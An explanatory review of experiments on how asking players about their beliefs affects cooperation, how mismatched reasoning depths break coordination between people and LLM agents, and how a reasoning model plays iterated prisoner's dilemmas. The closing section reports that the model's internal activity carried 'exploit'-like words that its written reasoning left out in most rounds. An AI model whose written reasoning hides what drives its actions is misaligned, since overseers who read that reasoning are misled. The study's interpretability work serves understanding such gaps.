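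Hoffmann used the same payoffs in one of 20 one-shot games that 122 people played in Mannheim. About half stated their beliefs while choosing their moves. The rest made all 20 choices before learning that they would have to state beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, 35 percent of those who stated beliefs as they chose cooperated, compared with 45 percent of those who had not yet been asked. The difference is in the same direction as Croson's but isn't statistically significant. With groups of about 60, a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of stating beliefs on cooperation runs from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 8.

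### What people notice when they think harder

Hoffmann's other games help explain why the effect might be hard to establish. Thirteen of the 20 were dominance-solvable, meaning players can find the equilibrium by repeatedly ruling out moves that never pay more than some alternative. In these games, people who stated beliefs chose the equilibrium move 68 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for those who did not. But some games also had an outcome outside the equilibrium that paid both players the same amount, and stating beliefs made equilibrium choices less likely in those games. In a regression covering all the games, the two effects were 14 percentage points each.

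The prisoner's dilemma belongs to both groups. Someone who studies the payoffs more closely may notice that defecting always earns more and so lean towards defecting, or notice that mutual cooperation gives both players 75 and lean towards cooperating. Asking people to think harder could therefore have little overall effect even if it changes many individual choices.

The evidence that people thought harder about the other player is weaker. The beliefs they stated were much the same whether they gave them during the games or afterwards. Sometimes a player can see that a move is bad only after realising that the opponent would never make a particular move. If the questions had improved this kind of reasoning, people who answered them should have chosen such bad moves less often, but they chose them in 4.2 games on average, almost as many as the others (4.4). The gap was wider for moves that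 a player could rule out from her own payoffs alone (1.4 games against 2), though it wasn't significant either (p = 0.12).

People acted on their beliefs more consistently when they stated them while choosing. Hoffmann suggests that people revised their beliefs when they had to put numbers on them, and that only those who did this while choosing could still change their moves to match. But in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) found that players in a set of one-shot games failed to make the best reply to their own stated beliefs almost half the time. Asking for beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on what these players did next.

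### Higher contributions when the questions are paid

Asking people about their beliefs can also raise cooperation. Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, compared people who earned money for accurate beliefs, people who stated beliefs without payment, and people who only played. The groups stayed together for ten rounds. People tended to contribute more when they were paid for accurate beliefs than when they stated beliefs without payment or only played. The abstract doesn't report the size of this effect or a difference between the other two conditions.

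The paid questions also made beliefs more accurate, and the link between what people expected and what they gave was slightly stronger. This fits a second explanation, in which the questions draw players' attention to what others contribute rather than to their own payoffs. Many people are conditional cooperators, so the effect of reminding them what others give should depend on what they expect.

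In Ridinger and McBride's norm model, a player might cooperate only if she expects at least half of the others to. Suppose she normally acts out of habit, but being asked what she expects makes her apply this test. She will then cooperate if she expects 60 percent of the others to cooperate and defect if she expects 40 percent. Asking could therefore raise cooperation in an optimistic group and lower it in a pessimistic one. Aoyagi and colleagues note in their appendix that people in Gächter and Renner's experiment expected others to contribute more than those others did, so these players were on the optimistic side.

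Repetition could matter too. Over ten rounds with the same group, even a selfish player may realise that contributing early will encourage the others to keep giving. No experiment described here varied the number of rounds to test this.

Other evidence on public goods games is mixed. In a 2000 comment on Croson's paper, Nathaniel Wilcox and Nick Feltovich found no effect of belief questions on contributions, according to Hoffmann. Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* combined 28 studies with 711 groups and found significantly lower contributions in experiments that asked for beliefs beforehand. However, Hoffmann points out that only a few of these experiments asked for beliefs. Those few may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and the analysis was published several years before Gächter and Renner's results.

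### Could players be hedging?

Paying players for correct guesses introduces a third possibility, that they use their stated beliefs as insurance. Suppose Ann earns $2 for correctly guessing Ben's move in the original prisoner's dilemma. If she cooperates and guesses that he will defect, she gets $6 if he cooperates and $3 if he defects, instead of the $1 she would get without the bonus. The guess therefore offsets part of her loss if he defects.

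But a defector can get the same protection. If Ann defects and guesses that Ben will too, she gets 8 if he cooperates and 5 if he defects, instead of 8 or 3 without the bonus. Ben's defection lowers her payoff from the main game by 5 whichever move she makes, so the bonus gives her no financial reason to switch to cooperating. It might still persuade someone who wants to cooperate but is afraid of being the only one.

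In Gächter and Renner's experiment, players who were paid for accurate guesses guessed more accurately, but they could still have been hedging. Players tended to overestimate contributions, so someone who lowered her estimate as insurance could have ended up closer to the truth. A better test is to pay each player for either the guess or the move, but never for both in the same game. Hoffmann did this and still found that belief questions changed play in some games, so hedging can't be the only cause. Experimenters who compared paying for both with paying for only one in a sequential prisoner's dilemma found no evidence that players hedged.

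### A repeated game with one large prize

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, varied how demanding the question was. They had 132 pairs of students play 36 rounds of a game called asymmetric matching pennies, with the same partner throughout. It isn't a social dilemma, because the players have opposed interests and no way to cooperate. It can show how stating beliefs affects reasoning, but not whether it makes people more cooperative. Each point in the table was worth 20 cents, and the row player's payoff comes first:

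| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses up** | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row player chooses down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The chance of winning $3.80 tempts the row player to choose "up". The column player can see this and has good reason to avoid "left".

In 40 pairs, players answered no questions. In 46 pairs, they guessed their partner's next move without payment for their guesses. In the remaining 46 pairs, they gave the probability of each move and earned up to 10 cents a round for accuracy. For example, a player who gave "left" a 70 percent chance earned 9.1 cents if the partner chose it and 5.1 cents if not. This method, called a quadratic scoring rule, gives players who don't mind risk a reason to answer honestly.

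Row players who stated probabilities made different choices in the first 12 rounds from those who answered no questions. The difference was only just significant in a simple comparison but much clearer in a model of how players learn (p = 0.001). In this model, row players who answered no questions started out as if they thought there was an 89 percent chance of "left", compared with 45 percent for those who stated probabilities. Column players actually chose "left" in the first round 40 and 35 percent of the time, so stating probabilities seems to have made row players' initial expectations much more realistic. Those who weren't asked needed about 20 rounds to catch up.

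The questions had no significant effect on column players, who had no large prize to distract them. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that belief questions change play only when a player's first impulse conflicts with what they would do after more thought. This could also explain Croson's results, because the high, equal payoff from mutual cooperation is appealing at first glance, while players who think carefully see the gain from defecting. But the explanation is a conjecture based on comparing a few games that also differ in other ways.

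Players who only guessed the partner's move behaved much like those who weren't asked anything. The paid players had to give exact probabilities and learn how the scoring rule worked. Either of these tasks, or the payment, could have made them think harder, so payment may not explain the difference, though it seemed to for Gächter and Renner. Croson found an effect with simple, unpaid guesses, perhaps because a small prompt matters more when people play the prisoner's dilemma only once.

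Some experiments that found no effect may also have had little chance of detecting one. Before running theirs, Rutström and Wilcox simulated two groups of players who learned in different ways, one by forming beliefs and the other by repeating moves that had paid off. With 40 pairs per group, a statistical test detected the difference in row players' late choices 85 percent of the time when the prize was 19, but only 11 percent of the time when it was 2. Low statistical power can't explain every failure to find an effect, because the simulations gave a 99 percent chance of detecting a difference in column players' early choices, and none appeared among real players.

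### When players already have experience

Rutström and Wilcox (2009) suggest that stating beliefs may substitute for experience. If so, being asked about their beliefs should affect people less once they have played for a while. Aoyagi and colleagues began asking about beliefs only after four games in their repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, and their results fit this prediction.

In the indefinitely repeated version, first-round cooperation was 11 percentage points higher after researchers began asking players about their beliefs. But cooperation was already rising as players gained experience, and the estimate fell to 2 points when the researchers adjusted for the number of games played. In the finitely repeated version, the difference was about 1 point before the adjustment and less than half a point after it. Neither adjusted estimate was statistically significant.

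This is the most direct evidence about repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but it comes from comparing the same people before and after the questions began. Everyone started answering at the same point, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusts for learning. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if players had stated their beliefs from the first game, when the questions might have mattered most.

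An experiment would need a comparison group to show whether thinking about the partner matters, one whose members answer an equally demanding question about something else, such as their own possible payoffs. Neither Hoffmann nor Rutström and Wilcox included one. If both kinds of question had the same effect, slowing down or studying the payoffs would be enough to explain it. Placebo prompts can serve the same purpose in tests of LLM agents.

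### Questions about second-order beliefs

All these experiments asked for first-order beliefs, and asking for second-order beliefs could have a different effect. If Ann has to predict Ben's move, she may notice that defecting pays more whatever he does. But if she has to say what he expects of her, she may think about how he will feel if she lets him down. If she thinks he expects her to cooperate, guilt aversion would then give her a reason to do so, even in a one-shot game.

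Ridinger and McBride, like Charness and Dufwenberg, asked for second-order beliefs only after players had made their choices, so the answers couldn't influence those choices. Ellingsen and colleagues came closer to testing for such an influence by telling players, before they chose, what their partners expected. This had no detectable effect on generosity, but players may take a partner's expectations more seriously if they have to work them out themselves.

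## Failures when partners reason to different depths

Cooperation can fail even when neither partner is selfish or careless. Suppose Ann and Ben are walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each expects the other to walk straight on, so both step to the same side and block each other again. They fail because each wrongly assumes that the other isn't making predictions too.

An agent of depth k assumes that its partner has depth k − 1, so its predictions are reliable only when that assumption is right. On this view, an extra layer of reasoning can help or hurt, depending on the partner.

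### Hunting a stag together

*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) turned the stag hunt into a game in which players approach their prey step by step. In the simulation, two hunters take turns moving along a line of 16 positions. Either hunter can catch the rabbit at position 4 without help, but catching the stag at position 12, which is worth more, takes both of them.

The simplest hunter, at depth 0, ignores the partner's goals and treats the partner's movements as aimless. Yoshida and colleagues call this first-order play. The stag is worth pursuing for this hunter only if the partner happens to be in the right place. A depth-1 hunter expects the partner to pursue prey too, so she can count on help even when the partner is further away. Each extra level of reasoning makes the stag more attractive. In simulations, two hunters who reasoned at the lowest depth usually ended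 up at the rabbit, while two who reasoned deeply ended up at the stag. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* reports a similar pattern for simulated hunters who misjudge probabilities as people often do.

In both sets of simulations, the hunters who reached the stag reasoned at the same high depth. A deep reasoner may wait at the stag for a shallow partner who never comes. Yoshida and colleagues therefore let their hunters estimate each other's depth from past moves and then play one level deeper. If both did this without limit, each would keep trying to get one step ahead of the other, so the model caps how deep each hunter thinks the partner could be. In one simulation, two hunters with different caps worked out each other's depth after about 20 moves and were then reasoning deeply enough to hunt the stag.

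Six people then played 40 rounds each of a repeated version against computer partners. They moved around a maze with two stationary rabbits and a stag that tried to escape. Each round, both hunters started with 15 points and lost one per move. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it, and the stag was worth 20 to each hunter. If Ann and Ben were playing, two possible rounds would look like this:

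| What happens | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| They catch the stag together on move 8 | 27 | 27 |
| Ben catches a rabbit on move 5 while Ann chases the stag | 10 | 20 |

Ben takes the rabbit because he doesn't expect Ann to help with the stag. Greed doesn't explain his choice, since he earns 7 points less by taking the rabbit.

One computer partner went for a rabbit unless both hunters were already close to the stag, while the other chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Yoshida and colleagues found that models with a fixed depth of reasoning fitted people's choices less well than models in which people estimated the partner's depth and adjusted their own. In the example they show, the player reasoned one level deeper than each partner, which is the best response in this model.

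Caring about the partner could produce similar behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues prove that two hunters who don't model each other at all can act exactly like two deep reasoners if each values the right mixture of both payoffs. But such hunters would play the same way with every partner, and the people in the experiment did not. Those people may have just noticed which partner usually went for rabbits, which is harder to rule out because the comparison didn't include a model of this simpler kind of learning. The experiment also had only six players, and their partners were two programs that never changed strategy, so it can't show what happens when two people try to adjust to each other.

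### Reasoning deeply and finding the right depth

Working through several layers of reasoning is a different skill from judging how many layers a partner uses. In *Cooperation and heterogeneity of the autistic mind*, Yoshida, Dziobek and colleagues (2010) used the repeated stag hunt to study autistic people, and their results suggest that a person can be better at one skill than the other. According to Kishida, Li and colleagues (2012), in *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder*, the study's model separately estimated how well players inferred their partner's depth and how well they planned ahead. How well they inferred depth was related to the severity of their symptoms, while how well they planned ahead was related to their intelligence test scores but not to their symptoms. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* adds that adults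 with more severe symptoms were more likely to stick to a fixed strategy.

Craig and colleagues also used a stag hunt in their experiment, in which people with more autistic traits cooperated less with a program that simulated mentalizing. They cooperated more with a program that chose its prey at random at the start of each game, after which there was no reasoning to work out. With the mentalizing program, they had trouble both signalling their own intentions and understanding the program's.

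In *Autism does not limit strategic thinking in the "beauty contest" game*, Pantelis and Kennedy (2017) tested how deeply autistic adults reason when they have no particular partner to track. Everyone in the game picks a number from 0 to 100 once, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down towards 0. Autistic adults reasoned at least as deeply as other adults. This is what we would expect if their difficulty in the stag hunt came from tracking a particular partner, though the two games differ in many other ways.

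The same paper suggests that many people don't adjust their depth of reasoning to the people they are playing with. In an experiment with 250 students, the winning number was 24, so anyone who reasoned down to 0 lost. Pantelis and Kennedy then asked the students whether they would have chosen differently if the others had a condition that made it very hard to see things from another person's perspective. A player who has thought about how the others reason should say yes, but about three-quarters said no. Those who said yes had chosen lower numbers in the real game (30 on average, compared with 39), and they now raised them to an average of 41. The question was hypothetical, however, and some students may simply have found it confusing.

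In *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had simulated agents that reasoned to different depths compete in four repeated games. Agents of depths 1 and 2 clearly outperformed opponents who reasoned less deeply, but a third level of depth added little. In games like these, a player who is one step ahead wins at the opponent's expense. When two players share a goal, both benefit if one predicts the other correctly, so only one needs to be a step ahead. It is harmful for both to try to be ahead of each other.

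### Taking a signal at face value

Two hunters could avoid much of this guesswork by signalling what they intend to do, but they must then interpret the signals. Landes, Howe and Kashima (2021), in *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation*, distinguish three ways of doing so:

- At level 0, people ignore the partner's signals and always cooperate or always defect.
- At level 1, they assume that the signal shows what the partner will do.
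- At level 2, they ask whether the signal is honest, given what the partner stands to gain and how reliable the partner seems.

These levels differ from those in the standard level-k model.

Landes and colleagues ran four experiments with 962 people in total. Each participant played several one-shot games, supposedly with different partners, and saw a computer-generated face look at a picture of a stag or a hare. They believed that this showed where the partner had looked just before choosing. In fact, there were no partners. Some people played a prisoner's dilemma. Others played a stag hunt with these payoffs, where the participant's points come first:

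| | Partner hunts the stag | Partner hunts the hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant hunts the stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Participant hunts the hare** | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

People seem to have used all three kinds of strategy. Some hunted the stag even after the face had looked at the hare, which fits level 0 but also confusion about the rules. A look at the stag made people more likely to cooperate. In the first two experiments, this effect was stronger in the stag hunt, where a partner has less reason to deceive, than in the prisoner's dilemma.

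In another experiment, Landes and colleagues told participants that the eye-tracking equipment had malfunctioned and that the partner's looks meant nothing. A look at the stag from an untrustworthy-looking partner still roughly doubled the odds of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with about a 13-fold increase among people who thought the equipment worked. Some people apparently kept following the partner's gaze without thinking about whether it was informative.

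The final experiment also showed participants how each partner had supposedly behaved in seven earlier games. Unreliable partners had looked at the stag at least five times but hunted it no more than three times. In the stag hunt, a partner's look at the stag multiplied participants' odds of cooperating by about 100 if the partner was reliable, but only by about 3 if the partner was unreliable. Most people evidently did consider whether the signal was honest.

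With these payoffs, suspicion can hurt two honest hunters. If p is the chance that Ben will hunt the stag, Ann earns 10p on average by hunting it too and 8p + 6(1 − p) by hunting the hare. The stag is better for her only if p is above 0.75. Suppose Ben looks at the stag and means to hunt it, but Ann thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he is bluffing. She hunts the hare and earns 8, while Ben earns nothing. If she had believed his signal, each would have earned 10.

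The participants had no real partners, so the experiments can't show how often such mismatches happen. Participants also made too few choices for Landes and colleagues to assign each person a level, so the results describe the mixture of strategies in a group. The researchers expected level-2 reasoning to take more effort, but having to remember a seven-digit number while playing didn't clearly push people towards simpler strategies.

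### Two agents that must choose differently

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested mismatched pairs directly, using LLM agents in common-interest tasks. They defined three kinds of agent:

- A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and chooses the action that looks best in the current situation.
- A ToM-1 agent predicts what a ToM-0 partner would do and chooses the action that goes best with it.
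- A ToM-2 agent predicts what a ToM-1 partner would do and chooses the action that goes best with that.

In general, a ToM-k agent picks the action a that maximises Q(s, â, a), where s is the current situation, â is what a ToM-(k − 1) partner would do in it, and Q is the total future reward the pair can expect. ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents have an explicit belief model, in which the LLM first predicts the partner's action by simulating a partner one level below. The LLM then chooses its own action from a prompt that includes this prediction. A ToM-0 agent skips the prediction, so it is close to a baseline agent.

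In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds, without communicating. They earn 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. In one version, each agent sees only what its partner did in the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A:

| Agent | What it expects from its partner | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | No separate prediction, so it responds to the partner's last move, A | Switches to B |
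| ToM-1 | A ToM-0 partner will switch to B | Stays with A |
| ToM-2 | A ToM-1 partner will stay with A | Switches to B |

Two ToM-0 agents therefore both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and never earn anything. Two ToM-1 agents each wait for the other to move, so both stay with A for the whole game. When a ToM-0 agent plays with a ToM-1 agent, the ToM-0 agent switches while the ToM-1 agent stays, so they earn points at once. They keep earning points because the ToM-0 agent goes on choosing the opposite of its partner's last move and the ToM-1 agent goes on expecting it to.

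ToM-2 agents act like ToM-0 agents here because there are only two options, so switching twice returns them to their original choice. They succeed with ToM-1 partners but fail with ToM-0 partners or with each other.

The results match this reasoning exactly. Every pair whose depths differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points, and every other pair earned 0. Two agents tossing coins would have earned 37.5 on average, so the badly matched pairs would have done much better by choosing at random.

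The agents that Mu and colleagues call "aligned" are therefore one level apart, not equally deep. Developers who build a team from copies of one agent with the same prompt get agents of equal depth, which are not aligned in this sense. A belief model can help or hurt depending on how many agents have it. Two ToM-0 agents earn 0. Giving one of them a first-order belief model raises the score to 75, and giving the same model to the other brings it back to 0.

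### Mazes and kitchens

In a second version of the game, agents saw how many times their partner had chosen each option, instead of seeing only the partner's latest choice. Pairs that were one level apart again earned 75 points, while the others averaged between 0 and 22. Most of the badly matched pairs kept alternating together until both options had come up about equally often. The counts then gave the agents no clear reason to prefer either option, and randomness in the LLM's answers occasionally led the two agents to choose differently.

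Mu and colleagues also used two maze tasks, in which each agent had to reach its own target. The agents moved at the same time and couldn't share a square, swap places or enter each other's target. In the first maze they had to choose routes that didn't block each other. The second was narrower, so one agent had to step away from its target to let the other pass.

The last task was a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it. The researchers rearranged the kitchen symmetrically so that neither agent had an obvious role. The results below are averages over 30 runs for each pair:

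| Task | Pairs one level apart | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A-or-B game, last move visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| A-or-B game, counts visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| First maze (steps, limit 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Second maze (steps, limit 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| *Overcooked* (steps, limit 100) | 43.8 to 51.0 | 83.5 to 100 |

Failed runs count as taking the maximum number of steps, so an average of 30 in a maze means no run succeeded within the limit.

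In the cooking game, failures can arise when both agents are approaching the pot and want the same square. A ToM-0 agent moves towards it regardless of its partner, so two ToM-0 agents collide. A ToM-1 agent predicts that its partner will move there, so it waits. Waiting is the right decision with a ToM-0 partner, but if both agents are ToM-1, they both wait and neither reaches the pot.

### An agent that estimates its partner's depth

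Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's depth of reasoning, much as the hunters do in Yoshida and colleagues' model. The agent simulates a ToM-0, a ToM-1 and a ToM-2 partner, and each simulation predicts the real partner's next move. The agent picks one prediction, responds to it, and then checks which simulations were right.

The researchers compared two rules for picking the prediction. Under "follow the leader", the agent uses the simulation that has made the fewest mistakes. Under "Hedge", it picks a simulation at random, giving more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes. Each mistake cuts a simulation's weight by about 63 percent.

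Both versions worked well with partners of fixed depth. In the A-or-B game, follow-the-leader agents earned 75 points with ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 with ToM-1 partners. The 5-point difference is consistent with an agent that first assumes a ToM-0 partner, fails once, and corrects itself. Hedge agents earned 70 to 73 points because they sometimes picked a poor prediction by chance.

When two follow-the-leader agents played each other, they earned nothing because they never chose differently. Suppose both have just chosen A and both assume a ToM-0 partner. Each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A. Each then sees that its partner behaved like a ToM-1 agent and expects it to stay again, so both switch to B. The ToM-1 prediction has now failed too, and because both agents keep revising their beliefs in the same way, they continue to match each other's choices.

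With the Hedge rule, agents could avoid this failure. The rule starts by giving equal weight to three simulations, two of which predict that the partner will switch and one that it will stay. Each agent therefore has a two-thirds chance of staying with A, so two Hedge agents have a 44 percent chance of choosing differently in the first round. They averaged 68 points when they could see only the last move, and 64 when they could see counts. In the mazes, they needed about 8 and 9 steps, compared with 21 and 27 for two follow-the-leader agents.

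The two rules did about equally well in *Overcooked*, where even two follow-the-leader agents finished in 51 steps. Mu and colleagues suggest that mismatches matter less in this task because the agents have more actions to choose from and often make imperfect decisions. Small differences between two copies of the same agent can then break a deadlock.

### How far these results extend

All of these agents ran on Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model much weaker than today's best. The experiments don't test whether a stronger model would avoid this failure. An agent running on one might detect after a few rounds that both agents keep making the same move, and switch to a different one. But two equally capable copies could detect the pattern at the same time and get stuck in the same way.

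The setup also made coordination unusually difficult. Mu and colleagues started each A-or-B game as though both agents had just made the same choice. Pairs that coordinate once tend to continue, so if the first moves had been random, about half of all pairs would have succeeded from the start. The agents couldn't send messages either, whereas in many real tasks one agent could tell the other which option it was taking.

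To see when depth matters less, Mu and colleagues added a third option to the A-or-B game and raised the model's temperature, which makes its answers more varied. Badly matched pairs now earned between 35 and 66 points, and pairs one level apart earned between 47 and 74, so some badly matched pairs did better than some well-matched ones. Two agents choosing at random among three options would choose differently two-thirds of the time and earn 50 points. Since the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

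These results also don't show that belief models made the agents worse than baseline agents. Pairs of ToM-0 agents failed as well, and in *Overcooked* they never finished within the limit. Pairs of ToM-1 agents did slightly better there, averaging 96 steps. In the first maze, pairs of ToM-1 agents averaged 23 steps, while pairs of ToM-0 agents always failed. The clearest case of harm when both agents had a belief model is the A-or-B game with counts, where pairs of ToM-0 agents averaged 12 points and pairs of ToM-1 agents earned none.

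Belief models did even better when the partners varied. Mu and colleagues had each kind of agent play *Overcooked* with a range of partners, including a planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. ToM-0 agents took 65 steps on average, ToM-1 agents 56, ToM-2 agents 60, and the two adaptive agents 48 and 49. Results varied greatly between runs, and the adaptive agents had a negligible advantage over the reinforcement-learning agent, which also averaged 49 steps. Still, a belief model seems to help an agent that doesn't know its partner, and it seems to help more if the agent can revise it.

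These results come from tasks with shared rewards. In a social dilemma, partners whose reasoning depths match more closely will not necessarily cooperate more, because accurate predictions can also help an agent exploit its partner.

### Can an agent overthink?

By 2024, researchers had noticed that deeper belief models sometimes gave worse results, and some blamed overthinking. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set up software teams of one LLM project manager and four LLM engineers, which worked on programming problems for five rounds. The manager, whose belief model had a depth of 1 or 2, predicted what the engineers would do and gave them instructions.

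Shao and colleagues tested five models of the time, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-sonnet, on two sets of problems. They report scores for the first and last rounds, which gives 20 comparisons between managers of depth 1 and managers of depth 2. Depth 1 scored higher in 14, depth 2 scored higher in 4, and 2 were ties. On average, depth 1 scored about 3 percentage points higher. Shao and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoners "may overthink and anticipate potential conflicts", making them more cautious and less cooperative.

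However, the score is the share of engineers whose actions the manager predicted correctly, so it doesn't measure caution or cooperation. A manager could score well by correctly predicting that an engineer will ignore its instructions, even if the team works badly together. The results therefore show that managers with the deeper belief model usually made slightly worse predictions, and there are at least two simpler explanations for that.

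One possible explanation for these failures is that the models of 2024 weren't very good at reasoning about what a partner expects. To predict an engineer at depth 2, a manager must first work out what the engineer expects from the manager, and then how the engineer will respond. A mistake in the first step can make the prediction wrong.

The other explanation is a mismatch in depth. If the engineers did their work without trying to predict the manager, depth 1 was right for the manager and depth 2 was one layer too many. Mu and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and their A-or-B game supports it. ToM-2 agents earned nothing with ToM-0 partners but the full 75 points with ToM-1 partners, so the second layer did no harm when the partner reasoned one layer deep.

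Some of their other results suggest that a second layer can itself lower scores. In the noisier game with three options, ToM-0 and ToM-1 agents playing together earned between 65 and 74 points. Pairs of ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents, also one level apart, earned between 47 and 70. With three options, two moves go equally well with any choice the partner makes, so a ToM-2 agent has to guess which of them a ToM-1 partner will pick, and each extra layer adds another guess of this kind.

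Shao and colleagues proposed changing partners instead of adapting reasoning depth. An agent looks for partners whose actions it predicts well and asks for a new match when its predictions fail. This could work in a large team, but not for two agents who have to work together.

Both kinds of manager in the main comparison had a belief model, so the comparison can't show whether a manager without one would have done better or worse. Testing this requires a baseline agent without a belief model and, preferably, a placebo prompt.

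## LLM agents that model a partner and then defect

If the exploitation view holds for LLM agents in social dilemmas, an agent should defect more once it recognises that its partner cooperates whatever happens. Researchers can look for this more directly in LLMs than in people, because a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and they can interrupt that reasoning partway to see what the model expects.

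*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from 2025, in 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 50 against each of five programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat and one played grim trigger. Each player got 3 points for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got 0. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt mentioned only a 70 percent chance of another round, so the model could not know when the game would end. Before each move, it saw the ten most recent rounds.

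With these payoffs, a player trying only to maximize its points should always defect against the three programs that ignore its moves. It should cooperate with tit-for-tat, because cooperating earns 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average, while always defecting earns 5 + 0.7/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 7.3. It should also cooperate with grim trigger until either player defects, then defect in every later round.

### Interrupting the model after each sentence

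The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and asked the model, in separate multiple-choice questions, which of the five types its opponent was and which move to make. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer to track how its belief and planned move changed during the reasoning. They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed, to separate sentences that affect the reasoning from padding.

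In round 14 of one game against the unconditional cooperator, the model repeated the prompt for ten sentences. It then wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, and the probability it gave to "always cooperates" began to rise. It reread the history several times and settled on that answer about halfway through its reasoning. Within about five more sentences, its probability of defecting rose sharply and stayed high.

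Across all the games and against every opponent, changes in the model's belief predicted later changes in its planned action better than the reverse. The gap was widest against the unconditional cooperator, where the belief typically reached its final value 40 percent of the way through the reasoning, compared with 88 percent against tit-for-tat. The action settled only at the very end. We would expect this order if beliefs guide actions, but the prompt may also have encouraged it by instructing the model to think about what the opponent was likely to do and then about its own best action.

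### The same skill with different partners

The researchers compared the model's answers before it had reasoned at all with its answers after the full reasoning:

| Opponent | Correct type named, before | Correct type named, after | Chance of the best move, before | Chance of the best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
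| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The first row shows the model learning to exploit an unconditional cooperator. In the first ten rounds, it assigned an average probability of 65 percent to the correct partner type and 60 percent to defection. By the last ten, these averages had risen to 100 and 98 percent. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the other 23, earning 136 points to its partner's 21. Each would have earned 90 if the model had cooperated in every round.

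This fits the exploitation view, though the prompt also asked the model to serve its own long-run interest. The model could defect without recognising its opponent. It rarely identified the random player but defected against it 87 percent of the time, because it usually defected when uncertain. Accurate beliefs therefore mattered most when the best move was to cooperate. When the model correctly identified tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate.

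How an accurate belief affects cooperation therefore depends on the partner, as in Ridinger and McBride's photograph experiment. But that experiment used one-shot games, so players couldn't learn from a partner's past moves or exploit the same partner repeatedly.

Not every LLM exploits partners who always cooperate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which models played 100-round games. Llama 3, released in 2024, was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated, whereas the DeepSeek model exploited that kind of opponent most.

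### Mistaking a reciprocator for a defector

Reasoning made the model's choices worse only against tit-for-tat. The model's chance of cooperating with this opponent fell from 71 percent before reasoning to 35 percent after it. As games went on, the model became less likely to recognise tit-for-tat and more likely to defect, so it retaliated needlessly against a partner that would have cooperated in return.

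The model's own defections helped cause the mistake. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with another, so after ten rounds of joint defection the visible history looks exactly like a game against an always-defector. The model could not tell the two apart from this history, but it could have found out by cooperating. Cooperating for two rounds, then continuing to cooperate only if the opponent cooperates in the second, earns 7 points on average against tit-for-tat and 1.6 against an always-defector. Continuing to defect earns 3.3 against either, so the test is worth making if the chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat is at least 32 percent.

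The model also made errors that missing evidence doesn't explain. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had named the right opponent earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. In one such round, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat until it came across one of its own old defections in the history, and it abandoned the idea within about eight sentences. The 94.6 percent figure may overstate how close the model was to the right answer, because it often switched back and forth between the options, and a long enough series of guesses will probably include the right one. Still, the figure shows that more reasoning can replace a correct belief with a wrong one. None of the programs was trying to outguess the model, so this failure can occur without a mismatch in reasoning depth.

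Like the people in Aoyagi and colleagues' repeated games, the DeepSeek model defected sometimes to exploit a partner and sometimes to protect itself, but it did both under a single set of rules. It defected against the unconditional cooperator because it had modeled that partner correctly. Its defection against tit-for-tat was largely due to misjudging the partner.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

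A model's written beliefs may leave out some of what affects its choice. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube therefore used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is most disposed to produce next. In one game against tit-for-tat, the method detected words such as "exploit" about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before the written reasoning mentioned exploitation. In 74 percent of rounds across the experiment, the method detected such words but the written reasoning never included them.

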